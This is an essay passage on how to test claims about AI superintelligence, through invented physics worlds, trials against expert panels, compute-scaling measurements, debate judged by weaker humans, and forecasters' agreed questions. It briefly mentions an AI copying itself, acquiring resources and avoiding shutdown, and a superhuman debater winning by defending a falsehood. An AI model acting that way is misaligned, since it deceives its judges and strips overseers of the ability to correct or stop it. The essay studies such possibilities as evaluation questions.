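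Models can't have learned invented physics from their training data, because nobody has written about it. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, takes models through four stages of reasoning in an unfamiliar physics, under rules fixed in advance. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores both whether a model understands a law and whether it predicts how objects move. But the designers of such worlds usually choose laws that a person could state in a few lines, and real laws may not be so simple. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* concludes from this that if AI could find the laws of invented worlds and rediscover old theories, but still found nothing comparable in real physics, the obstacle might be physics and not AI.

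How a test is graded matters as much as the training data. An examiner who knows general relativity could read 10,000 attempts and pick out the one that resembles it, but Einstein had no such examiner. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries lie on a narrow frontier of conjectures and are mixed with false conjectures even there. A fair test would therefore require the system to commit to one theory and say which measurements would support it.

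### A growing lead over teams of experts

Historical tests cover only discovery. For management, medicine or research strategy, a more direct test is whether machines beat teams of experts at work that no program can check. If the believers are right, machines should overtake the teams and then increase their lead with each generation. If the sceptics are right, machines should catch up mostly by being faster, then level off near or below the teams' performance. One narrow win would fit both views, so the test must cover several generations of models.

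A research funder could run this test by having an AI and a panel of scientists each choose projects, without telling the researchers who carry them out which side chose their project. Suppose 10 per cent of the panel's projects succeed and 15 per cent of the AI's do. The funder would need about 680 projects on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. At $1 million a project, the test would cost nearly $1.4 billion, and repeating it for the next model would cost the same. The expense may be one reason there is so little evidence of this kind.

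Speed is the main confound. A machine that reads a thousand applications while the panel reads fifty may win without having better judgement, as happened with persuasion. The funder could give both sides the same material and plenty of time, then repeat the comparison without limits. If the machine did better only in the second comparison, the result would support speed superintelligence but not quality superintelligence. The panel should also be free to use AI, because the useful comparison is with the best that people can do.

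*EurekaBench* (2026) comes closest to this test in science. Its agents ran experiments and proposed mechanisms to explain what they observed. They beat human scientists at predictive accuracy but fell well short at drawing scientific insights from the mechanisms. A sceptic would have predicted roughly this, because a program can check accuracy far more easily than insight. But the agents also focused too much on accuracy, so different training might narrow the gap.

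### What more computing power buys above the human level

Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities. Researchers could measure whether the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power changes as models pass the best humans. Sceptics who think that models inherit most of their ability from human writing should expect much smaller gains above that point, while those who accept the extrapolation have no reason to expect a drop there.

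A test of the imitation theory would need models that differ only in computing power and a scale that extends beyond human performance. Forecasting has such a scale in the Brier score. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power lowers a model's score by 0.02 until it matches the best human team. If the next two increases also lowered it by 0.02 each, that would count against the imitation theory. If they lowered it by only 0.003 each, the theory would look more plausible, but the gains might also have shrunk because the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. Running the same comparison in a field with known room for improvement would help distinguish these two explanations.

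Questions can also become easier from one season to the next. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) suggests a control for a related problem, telling whether a system has really improved itself. Testers keep a frozen copy of the system and give both versions the same new questions. If the revised system goes from 60 to 75 points while the frozen one goes from 60 to 68, only 7 of the 15 points are real improvement. Chojecki has tried the scale only on synthetic data, but the control is sensible for any claim about progress.

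AlphaZero's improvement at chess did not slow at the human level. The same finding in a field where results can't be checked perfectly would be much more informative.

### Concepts that people can use

A machine might also give experts a new idea that improves their own predictions. The history of general relativity is a good model for judging such an idea. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that the theory first explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers already knew. It then predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919. Fitting a known number is usually weak evidence, because anyone can adjust a theory until it fits. The Mercury result was stronger than most because Einstein had nothing to adjust.

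By this standard, a recent claim about quantum gravity is hard to count as evidence for either side. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page preprint written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and restores Einstein's equations at low energies. Both results agree with accepted physics, but neither is a new prediction. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to AI, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". A human also led the project, so it would be unclear whom to credit if it succeeded.

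Accurate predictions alone don't show that a system has found a concept. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. The model did this well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity and implied different laws for different sets of solar systems.

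A better test would be a randomised trial. Half of a group of biologists would learn a concept extracted from a machine, the other half would spend the same time on ordinary training, and both halves would predict the results of experiments nobody had done. The nearest precedent is the study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, but it had no control group. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), Been Kim, who worked on that study, says chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also doubts that scientists would be satisfied solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

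A machine could also fail this test because its concept was too complicated for any human to learn. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Passing the test would therefore be much stronger evidence than failing it.

### How weaker judges can measure a stronger system

The same difficulty affects the other tests. If a machine's judgement is better than every available examiner's, the examiners can't mark its work just by reading it, though they can still measure it in other ways.

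One way to tell a forecast from a speculation is to wait for outcomes and count how often the forecaster was right. People can do this without being good forecasters themselves. If an AI is right 60 per cent of the time on questions where guessing would be right half the time, about 200 independent questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It is easy to collect that many questions about next month. It is harder for the effects of an education policy over twenty years, because few questions are independent and the answers come too late to be of much use.

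Contests can provide evidence sooner. A beginner can't explain why one chess program's moves are better than another's but can see which program wins. When no rule decides the winner, two systems can argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check whether the debates had worked because they already knew the answers. The debaters' advantage also came from having read the stories rather than from being more intelligent than the judges. A superhuman debater might win by defending a simple falsehood against a complicated truth.

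Verification works when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with proofs in Lean. Examiners can also start from the answer. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask a machine to recover them. Hector Zenil's team used a related idea, basing a test of abstraction and prediction on the mathematical theory of randomness so that it wouldn't depend on what humans find difficult. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer language models did worse on it than older ones. The test covers only a few narrow skills, so this result doesn't mean that the newer models are less capable overall. Most tests with built-in answers are similarly narrow, because few people know how to start from a wise decision and construct a problem that calls for it.

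These methods also need people's time. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns that AI may produce discoveries faster than scientists can understand and audit them. A large number of unchecked results would be consistent with either superintelligence or a system that makes many mistakes.

### Attempts to agree on tests

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get opponents to name the observations that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views the most.

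Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which no short-term question about AI's abilities could fully settle. The study was also about catastrophe rather than superintelligence, and someone can expect superintelligence without expecting catastrophe.

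In November 2025, several of the people behind *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came in the near future. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon and that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. Record benchmark scores and failures at simple tasks are popular as evidence, but they therefore can't do much to settle the dispute between the two sides.

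Sarma and colleagues propose two observations that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are clear enough to be useful, although they mainly bear on when superintelligence would arrive. They also note that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data, which is a good reason to write down probabilities before the results arrive.

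The table shows what such a record might look like, using invented probabilities. The last two columns start from even odds.

| Observation within an agreed period | Probability if believers are right | Probability if sceptics are right | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another benchmark saturates | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| A large, leak-free model with a 1906 cutoff finds general relativity | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
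| AI's lead over expert teams grows for three generations without an automatic check | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Gains per unit of compute don't shrink above the human level | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Experts adopt a machine's concept and predict better with it | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

On these numbers, the Einstein test would change belief a lot if a model passed but only a little if it failed. The comparison with expert teams is the test most worth running, because either result would change belief a lot.

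### "Not yet" and "not real intelligence"

Even good tests can't settle the dispute if one side can always explain away the result. No amount of waiting can refute the claim that there will be a superintelligence some day. A single example would refute the claim that no machine will ever be superintelligent, but no number of failures could prove it.

Fisher and Severini explain that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, like Vinge, thinks a transformation is inevitable. He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. If language models stalled, he could say that their successor was on its way. His expectation of a singularity in the mid-2040s is riskier, because that date could pass without one.

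A prediction of superintelligence can be tested as time passes if it attaches probabilities to dates. Suppose a believer gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent, with each spreading the probability evenly over the decade. Someone who began by considering the two views equally likely should give the believer's view about 37 per cent after five years without superintelligence, and 10 per cent after ten. The believer can still say "not yet", but must accept that each year without superintelligence is evidence against their view.

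Sceptics can avoid being proved wrong by changing what counts as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, and people did stop treating chess as a test of intelligence after machines won. Changing the test is reasonable when a machine wins in a way that reveals nothing about the ability people were interested in. But a sceptic who never says in advance what would count has made no prediction about what machines can do. "It isn't real intelligence" may be a claim about consciousness or understanding, which would be compatible with a machine that outperforms every person at every task.

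*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) goes further than most sceptical arguments by stating a formal bound. It holds that a language model's knowledge is confined to its training data, and it claims to yield testable predictions about how performance changes as tasks become more novel. Experiments could refute these predictions, provided researchers measure a task's novelty before seeing whether the model succeeds. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a success by saying the task was less novel than it looked.

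Several claims on both sides could be proved wrong. *AI 2027* gave dates and intermediate steps, some of which have already come late. Hassabis expected AGI within five to eight years of February 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, and he has named a test for it, so he could be proved wrong by 2034. Among the sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about forecasting and persuasion that could fail. Zahavy's claim about language models could be refuted if he accepts a test on a model whose training data ends before 1907. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is the boldest, because one machine with human-level general intelligence would refute it, whatever the date.
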